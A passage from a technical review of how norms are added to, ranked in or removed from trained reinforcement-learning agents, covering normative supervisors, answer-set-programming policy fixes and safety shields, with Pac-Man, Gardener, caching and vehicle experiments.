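This procedure lets engineers add contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must be standing still. They tested it on a recorded position with one scared ghost directly to the east and another around the corner to the north-west. Moving east, moving west and stopping all counted as eating a ghost. With the new rule, moving east or west broke two norms and stopping broke one, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

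Counting violations ignores how important each rule is, and the superiority relation doesn't always help, because it decides between rules only if their conclusions contradict each other. Suppose the robot must make way for ambulances and must stay out of the park, but on a narrow street it can make way only by entering the park. "Make way" and "stay out" don't contradict each other as statements, so ranking one above the other changes nothing. In the thesis, Neufeld suggests adding a second copy of the more important rule, so that breaking it counts as two violations. This works, but it makes the norm base harder to read and maintain.

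Answer set programming, a different rule language, handles priorities more directly. Its solvers search for the best consistent set of conclusions. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) write each norm as a constraint with a level and a weight. The solver first minimises the total weight of the violated constraints at the highest level, then at each lower level in turn. If making way for ambulances has level 3 and staying out of the park has level 2, a robot that can make way only by entering the park will enter it. Weights allow several minor obligations together to match a major one at the same level.

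An engineer reprioritises norms in this system by changing their levels. Hatschka and colleagues give a procedure that computes the levels from a list of preferences. The least important norms get level 2, the norms just above them get level 3, and so on. Adding a norm at the bottom can therefore change the levels of many others, even though their order stays the same. Hatschka and colleagues also used their encoding to filter Pac-Man's actions, and report performance comparable to the supervisor's, with ethically preferable results.

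The original supervisor also restricts which norms an engineer can add, because it removes an action only if it can prove that the specific action is prohibited. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) illustrates the problem with a travelling merchant who is attacked by bandits and ought to negotiate. The merchant can negotiate by either unloading its goods or singing. Translating these options directly into obligations makes both unloading and singing obligatory. Since the merchant can take only one action at a time, each obligation forbids the other action.

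Neufeld solves this by redefining a violation. An action now violates a norm if the prover can derive an obligation but cannot derive that the agent fulfils it. Unloading and singing each fulfil the obligation to negotiate, so the merchant may choose either. But the prover must examine each action separately at every step, whereas the original version usually needs only one run. The new version also counts unfulfilled obligations instead of rules, so copying a rule no longer gives it more weight. Neufeld leaves weighted violations to future work.

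### The Pac-Man experiments

Neufeld and colleagues used a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which move at random. The agent gains 10 points for eating a food pellet, 200 for eating a scared ghost and 500 for winning, and loses 1 point per move. The agent trained for 250 games and then played 1,000 test games under each set of norms. The "vegan" norm base forbids eating either ghost. Deleting a single rule from it produces the "vegetarian" norm base, which forbids eating only the blue ghost.

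| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

Over 1,000 games, the agent ate about 0.043 ghosts per game under the vegan norms, compared with about 1.74 without norms. Its average score fell by 398 points, about 340 of which came from the ghosts it no longer ate, so detours and other side effects lowered the score only slightly. The supervisor's results were close to those of Noothigattu and colleagues, who trained an agent to obey the same norm in the same maze. Their agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,268.5 on average over 100 games.

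The vegetarian results show that deleting a rule can also restore earlier behaviour. The agent went back to eating orange ghosts almost as often as it had without norms, because its Q-values still contained the reward for doing so. A robot trained with a park penalty would not change back in this way.

The supervisor logs every case in which it finds no compliant action. Neufeld and colleagues used these logs and a proof to show that, under the vegan norms, this can happen only when Pac-Man stands between two scared ghosts or when a scared ghost blocks his only way out of a dead end. They also used the logs to find a gap in the norms. In an early vegetarian test of 100 games, Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost became scared just as Pac-Man reached it, and he ate it. No rule had forbidden the move, because the ghost was not yet scared when the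 supervisor checked.

Neufeld and colleagues then added a norm that keeps Pac-Man away from such places while a ghost is near. In the next 100 games he ate no blue ghosts. But in the tests of 1,000 games he ate none with or without the extra norm, so these results do not show that the norm made a difference. The researchers attribute the change to the longer training the agent had received by then. Small tests can also make the supervisor look better than it is. In the first paper's 100 vegan games, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate none.

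The experiments do not cleanly test changing the norms of a finished policy. In one variant of the vegan norms, the prohibition lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. Under this variant, the agent committed 55 violations in 1,000 games, which Neufeld and colleagues consider significantly more than the 43 under the plain vegan norms. They attribute this to the effect of the extra ghost rewards on what the agent learned, but that explanation only makes sense if the agent was still learning while the supervisor was active. The difference is also small enough to be chance. Blocking moves reduced a trained agent's wins far more in the small maze described earlier, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on how much room the agent has to go around an obstacle.

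On an ordinary laptop, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97. The search for a lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average. The sets of facts and rules were small, rarely with more than 50 rules, partly because the supervisor generates connecting rules only for the current positions. Neufeld and colleagues expect the delay to be a problem for agents that must process a lot of data very quickly.

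### Computing the verdicts in advance

The prover often repeats calculations, because the same norms apply in any two states with the same labels. Neufeld therefore proposes a normative filter, a table built before the agent starts. A program runs the prover once for each action under each combination of labels that occur in the rules, and stores the number of violations. The agent can then look up this number instead of waiting for a proof.

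In the merchant's environment, building the filter took 484 milliseconds. Training for 3,000 episodes with penalties for violations took 4,542 milliseconds with the prover and 21 with the filter. At these rates, the filter saves as much time as it took to build after about 330 episodes.

The main limitation is the size of the table, which doubles with each additional label. With ten labels and five actions, the table has 5,120 entries, which would take about six seconds to compute at the 1.1 milliseconds per proof measured in Pac-Man. With twenty labels, it has more than five million entries and would take about an hour and a half. Many label combinations may never occur in any state, and leaving them out would shorten the computation.

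Neufeld designed the filter to speed up training and does not discuss updates. But the rules and their ranking are inputs to the program that builds it, so after an update the old table may be wrong. An engineer can rebuild it from the new rules without any further experience, and often only part of it needs rebuilding. The city's three rules mention two labels, "concert" and "medicine", which form four combinations. With two actions, this makes eight entries:

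- Removing Ban can affect all eight, because Ban applies in every situation.
- Ranking Ban above Medicine can affect only the four entries in which the robot carries medicine.
- Adding Night introduces the label "after dark" and doubles the table to sixteen entries. The eight for daytime keep their old values, and the program has to compute the eight for night.

Rebuilding is enough only for a filter that blocks actions while the agent runs, not for one that supplied penalties during training.

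### The limits of checking one step

The supervisor's guarantee covers only the next action, so in the corridor example it would let the robot turn left. A faster prover or a better rule language would not prevent this, because the mistake happens before any norm applies.

A supervisor that minimises violations at each step can increase the total number of violations. Neufeld built a map with four dangerous areas that the merchant ought not to enter. The merchant cannot avoid the first. If it then enters the second, it commits no further violations, whereas if it stays out, it later has to pass through both of the others. A supervisor that checks only the next action rules out the better route, because entering the second area is a violation and staying out is not. An agent that Neufeld trained to minimise violations over the whole journey chose to enter the second area.

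Engineers can try to compensate by adding norms that keep the agent out of situations where it will have no lawful choice. For the delivery robot, a ban on turning left at the start would be enough. Neufeld and colleagues tried a similar precaution by forbidding Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets. The ghosts then never become scared, so he cannot eat them, and he can still win without the pellets. He ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but he won only 13.9 per cent of them, and his average score fell to 28.

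This happened for two reasons. First, the forbidden cells created four more places where the ghosts could trap Pac-Man, since he would not cross a power pellet even to escape. Second, the Q-values did not reflect the ban on those cells. When the supervisor removed the move that the policy ranked highest, the next best was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man waited beside the pellet until the situation changed or a ghost ate him. A still broader norm closed off whole regions around the power pellets, so he could not reach all the food and lost every game.

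A precautionary norm also requires someone to know in advance which places lead to trouble. These places are obvious on the robot's map, but in a large city with one-way streets, crowds and changing traffic, an engineer would have to trace the consequences of each turn and write a rule for every dangerous one. Neufeld and colleagues concede that workable rules like these may not always exist, and conclude that the supervisor needs an additional way to plan ahead.

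## Planning several steps ahead around a fixed policy

Adam and Eiter's planning method checks several actions ahead, whereas the normative supervisor corresponds to a planner that looks one step ahead. They designed the method for norms that appear after training. When someone notices that the agent violates such a norm, a planner takes over the choice of actions. It searches for actions that avoid further violations while departing as little as possible from the original policy. Adam and Eiter call the altered policy a policy fix.

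### Strict, utility-based and k-step fixes

The planner needs a model that lists which states can follow each action. Unlike a Markov decision process, this model contains no probabilities. Every violation carries a penalty p, and the planner judges a candidate policy π′ by the worst course of events that could follow from the current time t:

W(π′) = max over σ of Σ p(s, t′)

Here σ ranges over every course of events possible under π′, and the sum adds the penalties for the states s that the agent visits at times t′ after t. A policy fix is a policy with the lowest possible W. If several policies share the lowest value, the planner chooses the one whose actions rank highest in the trained Q-table. The fix is strict if W is 0, meaning that no violation can occur.

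A utility-based fix trades off violations against task reward. It maximises r(π′) − W(π′), the expected task reward from now on minus the penalty for violations. On the delivery robot's second map, the left route through the park is worth 7 and the right route along the street is worth 5. If entering the park again carries a penalty of 4, the left route scores 7 − 4 = 3 and the robot takes the street. With a penalty of 1, the left route scores 7 − 1 = 6 and the robot goes through the park. A strict fix would send it along the street in both cases.

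Computing either kind of fix for the whole future is usually too slow. The planner must find a conformant plan, a fixed sequence of actions that works however the environment behaves, and the memory this requires can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Adam and Eiter therefore use k-step fixes, which cover only the next k actions. By default, the agent carries out the first action of the plan and then plans again.

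Judging plans by their worst case ignores how likely that case is. If one plan is certain to kill a frog and another kills it only if the frog makes a single unlikely move, both have the same W, so the policy's ranking decides between them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this by computing the probability of a violation within the next k steps and blocking an action if that probability exceeds a threshold. But this requires the engineer to know the transition probabilities.

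### Why the corridor needs two steps

With k = 1, the robot turns left into the one-way corridor, as it would under the supervisor. With k = 2, the planner compares "left, then ahead", which ends in the park, with "right, then ahead", which stays on the street. Only the street plan has a penalty of 0, so the robot turns right.

This assumes that the robot moves at every step. If it can also wait, "left, then wait" complies as well, and would still comply at k = 100 if the robot kept waiting. The policy's ranking might favour this plan. If the planner summed the Q-values of the chosen actions, waiting in the corridor would score 7 + 7 = 14 and the street 5 + 6 = 11. Adam and Eiter discourage such plans by penalising repeated states and adding a reward for reaching the target. They also give the policy's preferences more weight when the agent returns to a cell, which helps get it moving again.

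The horizon must cover every step from the agent's last free choice to the violation. If the corridor were ten cells long, the robot would need k = 11. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* recommends a horizon longer than the number of steps between two neighbouring decision points. The merchant who should enter one dangerous area to avoid two later ones also needs a planner that looks far enough ahead to include those two.

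### Generating and checking plans

Adam and Eiter write the planner in answer set programming, the rule language that Hatschka and colleagues used to rank norms. The solver computes answer sets, each representing one solution. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) surveys how this language is used to find action sequences that turn a given state into a desired one.

For Gardener, the grid game in which the agent must not trample plants, the program that generates plans has five parts:

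1. Facts give the positions of the agent, the walls and the plants.
2. A choice rule says that the agent moves north, south, east or west at each time from 1 to k. For k = 6, this allows 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences.
3. Transition rules work out the effect of each move. Moving west, for example, lowers the agent's column by one.
4. A weak constraint, which a solution may violate at a cost, adds a penalty whenever the agent stands on a plant.
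5. An optimisation rule at a lower priority favours the actions that the trained policy ranks highest.

The solver first minimises the penalties and then uses the policy's ranking to break ties. In a utility-based fix, the engineer instead weighs the penalties against the rewards.

In a second version of the game, frogs also move around the grid at random, and the agent must not step on them either. The agent needs a plan that works wherever the frogs go, but adding rules for their moves in the same way would not guarantee one. The solver would look for any consistent solution, so it would accept a plan that works only if the frogs happen to stay out of the way.

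Adam and Eiter solve this with saturation. For each candidate plan, a second part of the program checks the frogs' possible moves. If the agent stays clear of the frogs at all k steps, the program adds every possible frog move to the solution at once, producing a large "saturated" set. A further rule accepts only saturated sets. Answer sets must also be minimal, so a saturated set is rejected if a smaller set satisfies the same rules. Any sequence of frog moves that leads to a violation provides such a smaller set, so a plan is accepted only if no sequence of frog moves can make it fail.

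Sometimes no plan passes this test. The program may then mark individual time steps as "bad", which excuses any violation at those steps, and the solver minimizes the number of bad steps.

A conformant plan cannot contain instructions such as "see which way the frog goes, then take the other side", so an agent that can react to the frog may have a safe way forward even when the planner finds no compliant sequence. Replanning after each move partly makes up for this, because each new plan starts from the frog's actual position.

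Much of the computing time goes into replacing the variables in the rules with every possible value. Adam and Eiter do most of this work once, at the start, and then only switch facts on and off as the state changes. They also store rows and columns separately. On a 100-by-100 grid, comparing the positions of the agent and a frog takes up to 100 million rules per time step if each position is a single fact, but only 10,000 if the program compares columns alone. The program includes only the cells within a radius r of the agent, so the time per decision hardly depends on the size of the grid.

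### Gardener

Adam and Eiter generated 80 maps without frogs and 80 with them, on grids from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100 cells. A quarter of the cells were walls. The largest grids in the table below had either 1,000 plants and no frogs, or 250 plants and 250 frogs. The policy was trained only to reach the target quickly. The planner used utility-based fixes so that the agent would not get stuck when no strict fix existed. The penalty for a kill was higher than the reward for any action.

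| Radius r | Horizon k | Plants killed (no frogs) | Time per decision | Plants and frogs killed (with frogs) | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | – | 11.2 | – | 6.80 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.18 s | 3.26 | 0.28 s |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.20 s | 1.74 | 0.47 s |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 1.50 | 1.44 s |
| 5 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.27 s | 3.02 | 0.42 s |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 1.66 | 1.42 s |
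| 5 | 6 | 2.7 | 0.41 s | 1.68 | 6.53 s |

Without frogs, extending the horizon from four to six steps helped only with the larger radius. At r = 3, the last steps of a six-step plan can reach cells that the program does not include, so the planner cannot avoid plants there.

With frogs, the agent killed slightly more plants and frogs at r = 5 and k = 6, the setting that needed the most computation, than at r = 3 and k = 6, and each decision took more than four times as long. The program also needed 55 seconds to start up. Carrying out two actions of each plan before replanning halved the average time per decision and made little difference to the number of kills, but 3.3 seconds per move would still be too slow for a robot in traffic.

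The kill counts do not separate plants that the agent could not avoid from those that it trampled to complete the task. The rewards for several actions together can outweigh a penalty that is higher than the reward for any single action. Adam and Eiter's table also omits the length of the journeys, so readers cannot tell how much the detours lengthened them.

### Pac-Man

In Pac-Man, even one step of planning removed most violations. The largest maze, originalClassic, measures 28 by 27 cells and has four ghosts. Adam and Eiter played 1,000 games with each setting. The results under the vegan norm were:

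| Radius r | Horizon k | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | – | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.07 | 76% | 2,014 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.05 | 83% | 2,120 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09 | 78% | 2,023 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |

All settings reduced the average number of ghosts eaten per game to 0.09 or fewer. A longer horizon mainly improved the agent's play. At r = 5, extending the horizon from one step to six raised the share of games won by ten percentage points and the average score by 189. The score stayed below the original 2,581 because each ghost is worth 200 points and the agent ate 2.25 fewer per game, a loss of about 450 points. The score was only 369 points below the original, so the agent made up some of that loss elsewhere, partly by winning more often. It is less clear why it won more often than the policy alone, since the norm only forbids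 eating ghosts. With 1,000 games per setting, a difference of seven percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Another norm allowed Pac-Man to eat only the blue ghost. At r = 5 and k = 6, the number of other ghosts he ate fell from 1.68 to 0.02 per game, while the number of blue ghosts fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. The average decision took at most 54 milliseconds.

Other researchers have found larger gains from looking ahead during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), an agent learned Pac-Man while a logic program restricted its moves. Extending the program's horizon from one step to two considerably improved safety and reward, but computing time grew exponentially with the horizon. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a planner worked with a horizon of five steps but not with a horizon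 of one. Those agents could adapt to the planner as they learned, which Adam and Eiter's fixed policy cannot do.

Policy fixes also work with neural networks, though less well than training with the norm. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) tested them on a neural-network Pac-Man agent before training the fixes into the policy. Neufeld and colleagues compared the results with those of their own agents, which learned from penalties from the start. Under the vegan norm, the agent with policy fixes ate 0.19 ghosts per game and won 88 per cent of its games. The agents trained with penalties ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game and won 89 to 93 per cent.

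### Network caching

Adam and Eiter's third experiment concerns a router that stores copies of popular content to answer requests faster. Its cache holds 18 packages, and by default it makes room for a new one by discarding the one that has gone unused longest. This is a standard hand-written rule, so the experiment shows that the planner can work around a fixed policy, but not that it can correct a learned one.

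The researchers added two norms. A router must not keep news for more than 10 time steps, and it must not discard government content less than 20 time steps old. They simulated a network of five consumers, five routers and three content providers for 30 seconds in each of five scenarios, with k = 3. Across all five scenarios, violations of the news norm fell from 5,290 to 370, and violations of the government norm fell from 287 to 88.

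All 88 remaining violations of the government norm occurred in one scenario, where the default rule had caused 95. Consumers requested so much government content that it filled the cache. If 19 government packages arrive within 20 steps and the router has to store them all, it must discard one too early, and a longer horizon cannot prevent this.

Following the norms seemed to reduce performance only slightly, since the number of requests that the router answered from its cache fell in only one scenario, from 10 to 7. But the router answered at most 10 requests from its cache in any scenario, so these results are weak evidence of how the norms would affect a busy network.

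### Does planning replace retraining?

A policy fix leaves the trained Q-values unchanged and uses no new experience, so the agent can comply with a new norm without retraining. But an engineer has to write a model of the environment, including everything other agents might do. With a complete model, the engineer could compute a new policy directly instead, so the fix is most useful when the model covers only the agent's surroundings. In Gardener, the planner works out the next few moves, and the policy's ranking guides the agent across the rest of the grid.

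An incomplete model can cause problems even a few steps ahead. In *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, Schmitt (2025) used a similar planner to guide an agent while it learned to cross a frozen lake. The planner had no information about how a second figure on the ice moved. The agent learned norms about fixed features of the lake, but had difficulty with norms about moving objects and with contrary-to-duty obligations. This is only indirect evidence about correcting a trained policy, because Schmitt's planner operated during training, but a planner that corrects a trained policy relies on its model in the same way.

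The method is also limited to norms that apply at every moment, as Neufeld and colleagues point out. A deadline would be difficult for a short-horizon planner even if the program could express it. Suppose the robot must deliver a parcel before noon and the trip takes five moves. With k = 2, the planner finds no violation until two moves before noon, when the robot can no longer arrive in time.

All three experiments add norms to a policy that was formed without them. A policy fix does not help remove a norm that the robot learned through penalties in training. After the city lifts the park ban, the planner has no violations to avoid, so it follows the policy's old ranking and the robot still takes the street.

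Adam and Eiter present policy fixes as a way to keep the agent running until engineers have trained a new policy. Training time depends on the task. Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man agents needed 2.5 to 5 million training steps to learn the vegan norm, or roughly 40 to 75 minutes on one processor core at the speed they report. Finding suitable penalties took far longer because they trained 500 policies for each set of norms. A planner can apply the norm in the meantime, but it can't prevent the first violation if engineers wait for one before switching it on.

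### What a compliant plan proves

If the planner finds a strict plan of k actions, the agent can carry out the whole plan without a violation, whatever the environment does, provided the model is correct and contains everything relevant. The same is true of a utility-based plan only if its penalty is 0.

Limiting the model to nearby cells weakens this guarantee. The agent and a frog can approach each other by two cells per step, so a frog just outside the radius r can reach the agent in just over r/2 steps. With r = 5 and k = 6, the plan therefore rules out all frog collisions only for the first two steps.

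A compliant plan also does not show that the agent can keep complying after step k, as the left turn into the corridor illustrates. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), which develops a safety filter for control systems, makes the same point about safety checks over a limited period. Replanning at every step does not remove the problem. If the robot has a strict plan for k steps and finds no new one after the first step, it can still follow the old plan for the remaining k − 1 steps, but after that it may have to violate the norm.

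One remedy is to estimate what happens beyond the planning horizon. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this with safety critics, which are learned estimates of danger after the simulated path ends. After a norm update, however, the critics would need further training before they could account for the new norm.

The engineer can also restrict where a plan may end. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) suggests that every plan should end in a safe state where the system can stop. A delivery robot could meet this condition by ending its plan on a stretch of street where it may park for as long as necessary. If the engineer leaves the corridor off the list of permitted end states because a parked robot would block it, even a planner with k = 1 will reject the left turn. The engineer then has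 to know which states belong on the list, and may have to update it when a norm changes.

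## Computing safe actions in advance and recombining them

For rules that the agent must never break, a shield provides lasting assurance, which a k-step plan does not. Before deployment, a program computes all the states from which the agent can follow the rules forever. The shield then allows only actions that keep the agent within those states. This requires engineers to supply a model of every state and move relevant to the rules, whereas a planner needs only a model of the agent's surroundings.

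A norm update changes which states are safe, so the old shield is no longer correct. In 2025, three research groups published methods for adjusting a shield while the agent is in use. One method combines shields built in advance for single rules, another covers goals that the agent must eventually reach, and the third rewrites the rules when the environment behaves unexpectedly.

### From a model to permitted actions

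The model lists the states, the actions and, for each state s and action a, the set f(s, a) of states that might follow. Like the planner's model, it contains no probabilities. The safety specification requires the agent to always stay within a set G of allowed states, written □G in temporal logic. For the park ban, G contains every place except the park.

The program treats the problem as a game between two players. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment then chooses any of the states that might follow. The agent wins if it stays in G for ever. The winning region W contains the states from which some strategy wins whatever the environment does. The program finds it by elimination:

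1. Start with W = G.
2. Delete every state in which each available action could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

Each round thus replaces W with

W ∩ { s : f(s, a) ⊆ W for some action a }

In every state that remains, the agent has at least one action whose possible results all lie in W. These are the permitted actions.

On the delivery robot's second map, the left route runs from the start through a one-way corridor and the park to the goal, and the right route follows four stretches of street. Suppose the robot must keep moving until it reaches the goal, where it can stay. Under the park ban, W at first contains the start, the corridor, the street and the goal. The first round deletes the corridor, because its only move leads into the park. The second round deletes nothing, because the robot can still turn right at the start. The shield therefore blocks the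 left turn, which the policy prefers, even though standing in the corridor breaks no rule.

If the corridor were ten cells long, the program would delete one cell per round, starting next to the park, and would reach the same result after ten rounds, so nobody has to choose a horizon. Deadlines work the same way if the model includes a clock and the norm's monitor. If a delivery takes five moves and only four remain before noon, the robot can no longer meet the deadline, so the program deletes that state and every state that unavoidably leads to it.

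The guarantee covers every outcome the model allows, however unlikely. Suppose roadworks might divert the robot from the second stretch of street into the park. The program then deletes the second stretch, then the first, then the start, because both routes can now end in the park. As a result, the shield allows no action at the start, even if roadworks occur only once in ten years.

During operation, the shield passes on the policy's action if it is permitted and otherwise replaces it. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that a shield which intervenes as little as possible must work this way. They replace a blocked action with the numerically closest permitted one, such as a slightly smaller steering angle. This choice may be poor in the long run, and they regard finding the best replacement as an open problem.

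A safety specification also permits standing still. If the robot may wait, it can avoid the park forever by waiting in the corridor, so the corridor is in the winning region and the shield allows the robot to enter it. The robot then complies with the ban but never delivers its parcel.

### Why two shields cannot simply be intersected

Adding a prohibition makes G smaller, so the old shield may permit actions that are no longer safe. An engineer might build a second shield for the new norm and permit only actions that both permit, but this can leave the agent with no permitted action.

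Suppose the robot reaches a junction where it can take the street or enter a passage. The passage has an east exit and a west exit, and the robot cannot turn back or wait inside. One norm forbids the east exit and another forbids the west exit.

| Place | Permitted if only east is forbidden | Permitted if only west is forbidden | Permitted by both shields | Permitted after recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
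| Junction | passage, street | passage, street | passage, street | street |
| Passage | west exit | east exit | nothing | outside the winning region |

Each shield lets the robot into the passage because each leaves one exit open. The combined shield also lets it in, but then blocks both exits. In general, the winning region for two norms together lies within the overlap of their separate winning regions and can be smaller than that overlap.

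The program therefore has to run the elimination again after intersecting the shields. It deletes states where the shields share no permitted action, blocks actions that might lead to those states, and repeats this until every remaining state has a permitted action. In the example, it deletes the passage and then blocks the turn into it. It never has to recheck an action that one of the original shields blocked, because an action that is unsafe under one norm stays unsafe when the city adds another.

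Removing a norm makes G larger. Elimination only deletes states, so it cannot restore the ones it deleted because of the removed norm. The program must start again from the larger G, unless the engineer has kept a separate shield for each of the other norms. The old shield remains safe but blocks more than necessary, so the engineer can leave it running during the recomputation.

As with the normative supervisor, lifting the ban restores the robot's old behaviour only if the policy learned the park route before the ban.

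### Building a shield for each rule in advance

Corsi and colleagues keep a separate shield for each rule and combine them when the specification changes. They start from a finite list of safe sets G₁, …, Gₙ, one for each rule that might come into force. The specification at any moment is the intersection of some of these sets. Ten rules allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Building a shield for every combination in advance would make updates instant but would take too long when there are many rules. Building a shield from scratch each time the rules change needs no preparation but delays the update.

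Their algorithm divides the work:

1. Before deployment, it computes one shield for each rule, so ten rules need ten shields.
2. At an update, it selects the shields of the rules in force and keeps only the actions that all of them permit.
3. It redirects every other action to an artificial "failure" state.
4. It runs the usual elimination on this modified model, with the failure state as the only forbidden state.

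The last step uses the same procedure as building a shield from scratch, but on a smaller problem. Each round takes time proportional to the number of possible moves, so the program saves time by ignoring all moves into the failure state. The procedure also tends to need fewer rounds, since the individual shields have already excluded many states.

Corsi and colleagues prove that this shortcut excludes no safe strategy. A strategy that never runs out of actions keeps both rules if and only if it uses only actions that both shields permit. An action that both shields permit is safe under each rule, so a strategy that always has such an action keeps both. Conversely, a strategy that keeps both rules keeps each one separately, and each shield permits every action that is safe under its own rule, so both shields permit everything the strategy does. The converse fails if either shield is stricter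 than necessary, because any action it blocks needlessly stays blocked in every combination.

The method was tested on a simulated vehicle that drives among unknown obstacles. The vehicle has a position and a heading, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning sets its speed and steering. Small disturbances affect its movement. The shield can detect obstacles only within a square around the vehicle, so its safety specification changes as the vehicle moves.

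Position and heading are continuous, so the program divides them into a grid. It counts an action as safe only if the action leads from every point in the current cell to a safe cell, whatever the disturbance. This makes the shield reliable. The shield permits every action that passes this test, but the test may exclude states and actions that are in fact safe. A finer grid excludes fewer of them but takes longer to process.

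Each grid cell that an obstacle might occupy has its own shield. The coarsest grid has 20 × 20 = 400 such cells, so preparing for all combinations would mean building 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. The preparation times for the individual shields, on a personal computer, were:

| Width of a position cell | Building the model | Computing the shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
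| 0.06 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

On 70 random navigation problems for each grid, combining the prepared shields took an average of between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. This was almost always faster than building a shield from scratch, and up to five times faster on the finest grid. The vehicle never hit an obstacle, consistent with the safety proof.

These times are long for a vehicle that needs a recomputation at almost every 0.1-second step of its model, but short for a city that changes its bylaws a few times a year, because each norm update would usually need only one.

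The method requires engineers to list the possible rules beforehand, but these rules can be very small. With one shield per grid cell, an engineer can ban any area, including a playground that nobody thought of during the design, by selecting the cells it covers. To repeal the ban, the engineer leaves those shields out of the next combination. The method cannot prioritize some rules over others, because every selected rule is absolute. If "make way for ambulances" conflicts with "stay out of the park" in some state, that state is removed from the winning region, regardless of the order of the norms. Norms about sequences of events would need monitors in the model, and Corsi and colleagues leave richer temporal specifications to future work.

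They also had to ensure that the vehicle can switch safely from one shield to the next. Each shield treats everything outside the visible square as forbidden, so it keeps the vehicle inside the area that the vehicle can see. If the next shield's winning region does not contain the vehicle's position, the vehicle keeps using the old shield until a later one does. They prove that this is safe as long as obstacles do not move. The proof does not carry over to a new norm, because a newly visible obstacle lies in an area that the old shield already treated as forbidden, whereas a new norm can ban ground where the old shield still lets the vehicle drive.

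In some simulations the vehicle got stuck and made no further progress, much like the robot waiting in the corridor.

### Goals that the agent must eventually meet

To rule out such standstills, a specification must also require something to happen. Suppose the city requires delivery robots to keep returning to the depot for inspection, with no fixed deadline. Blocking actions cannot enforce this norm, because no single trip past the depot violates it. The robot can always return later, but it violates the norm if it drives past every time.

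Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present shields for all ω-regular specifications. These are the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, and they include "never enter the park", "visit the depot again and again" and "use the goods lift only a limited number of times". The shields rely on a strategy template, which consists of three lists:

- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take.
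- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often.
- Live groups. If the agent keeps coming back to places where an action from such a group is available, it must keep taking one of those actions.

The template describes infinitely many strategies, all of which meet the specification. In the inspection example, a live group might contain the turn towards the depot at one junction. The robot may skip the turn on any particular visit to the junction, but not on every later visit.

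The policy must assign a probability to each action, and the shield changes these probabilities at every step. If the policy takes action a with probability μ(a), the shield first computes

- 0, if a is unsafe
- μ(a) − γ × (number of times the agent has taken a so far), if a is co-live
- μ(a) + γ × (number of visits since the agent last took an action from the group), if a belongs to a live group

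Other actions keep their probability. The shield sets negative values to 0 and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. It then drops any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. The number γ determines how strongly the shield pushes the agent towards its goals, and an operator can change it at any time.

Suppose the policy turns towards the depot with probability 0.2 and drives on with probability 0.8, and θ is 0.1. After the robot has driven on three times, a γ of 0.1 gives the depot turn a value of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which rescales to a probability of 0.5/1.3, or 38 per cent. With a γ of 1, the probability is 80 per cent. Once the probability of driving on falls to θ, 0.1, the shield drops that action and the robot must turn. This takes 70 visits with a γ of 0.1 and 7 with a γ of 1.

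A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value gives every other action a probability of 0. If that action is unsafe, the shield has no nonzero probabilities left to rescale. Anand and colleagues avoid this by first adding a small probability to every action.

Their main theorem states that the shielded policy always follows the template, so any run that starts in the winning region meets the specification. This holds either for every possible behaviour of the environment or with probability 1, depending on how the engineer sets up the game. In both cases the program requires a list of the possible moves but not their probabilities. The time to compute a template grows polynomially with the number of states, but the exponent rises with the complexity of the goal. "Visit the depot again and again" is among the simplest goals.

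Several templates can apply at once. When a new goal arrives, the program computes a template for it and merges it with the existing ones. As with intersecting shields, one template may require an action that another forbids, so the merging algorithm has to produce a template without such conflicts. The guarantee still holds if the agent is inside the combined winning region when the update happens. Anand and colleagues argue that for most robots a new goal does not shrink this region, because a robot can usually retrace its path and reach any relevant place from any safe position, though this argument fails for one-way corridors.

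If broken equipment makes an action permanently unavailable, the program can add that action to the unsafe list and resolve any resulting conflicts. It could add a new prohibition on an action to the template in the same way.

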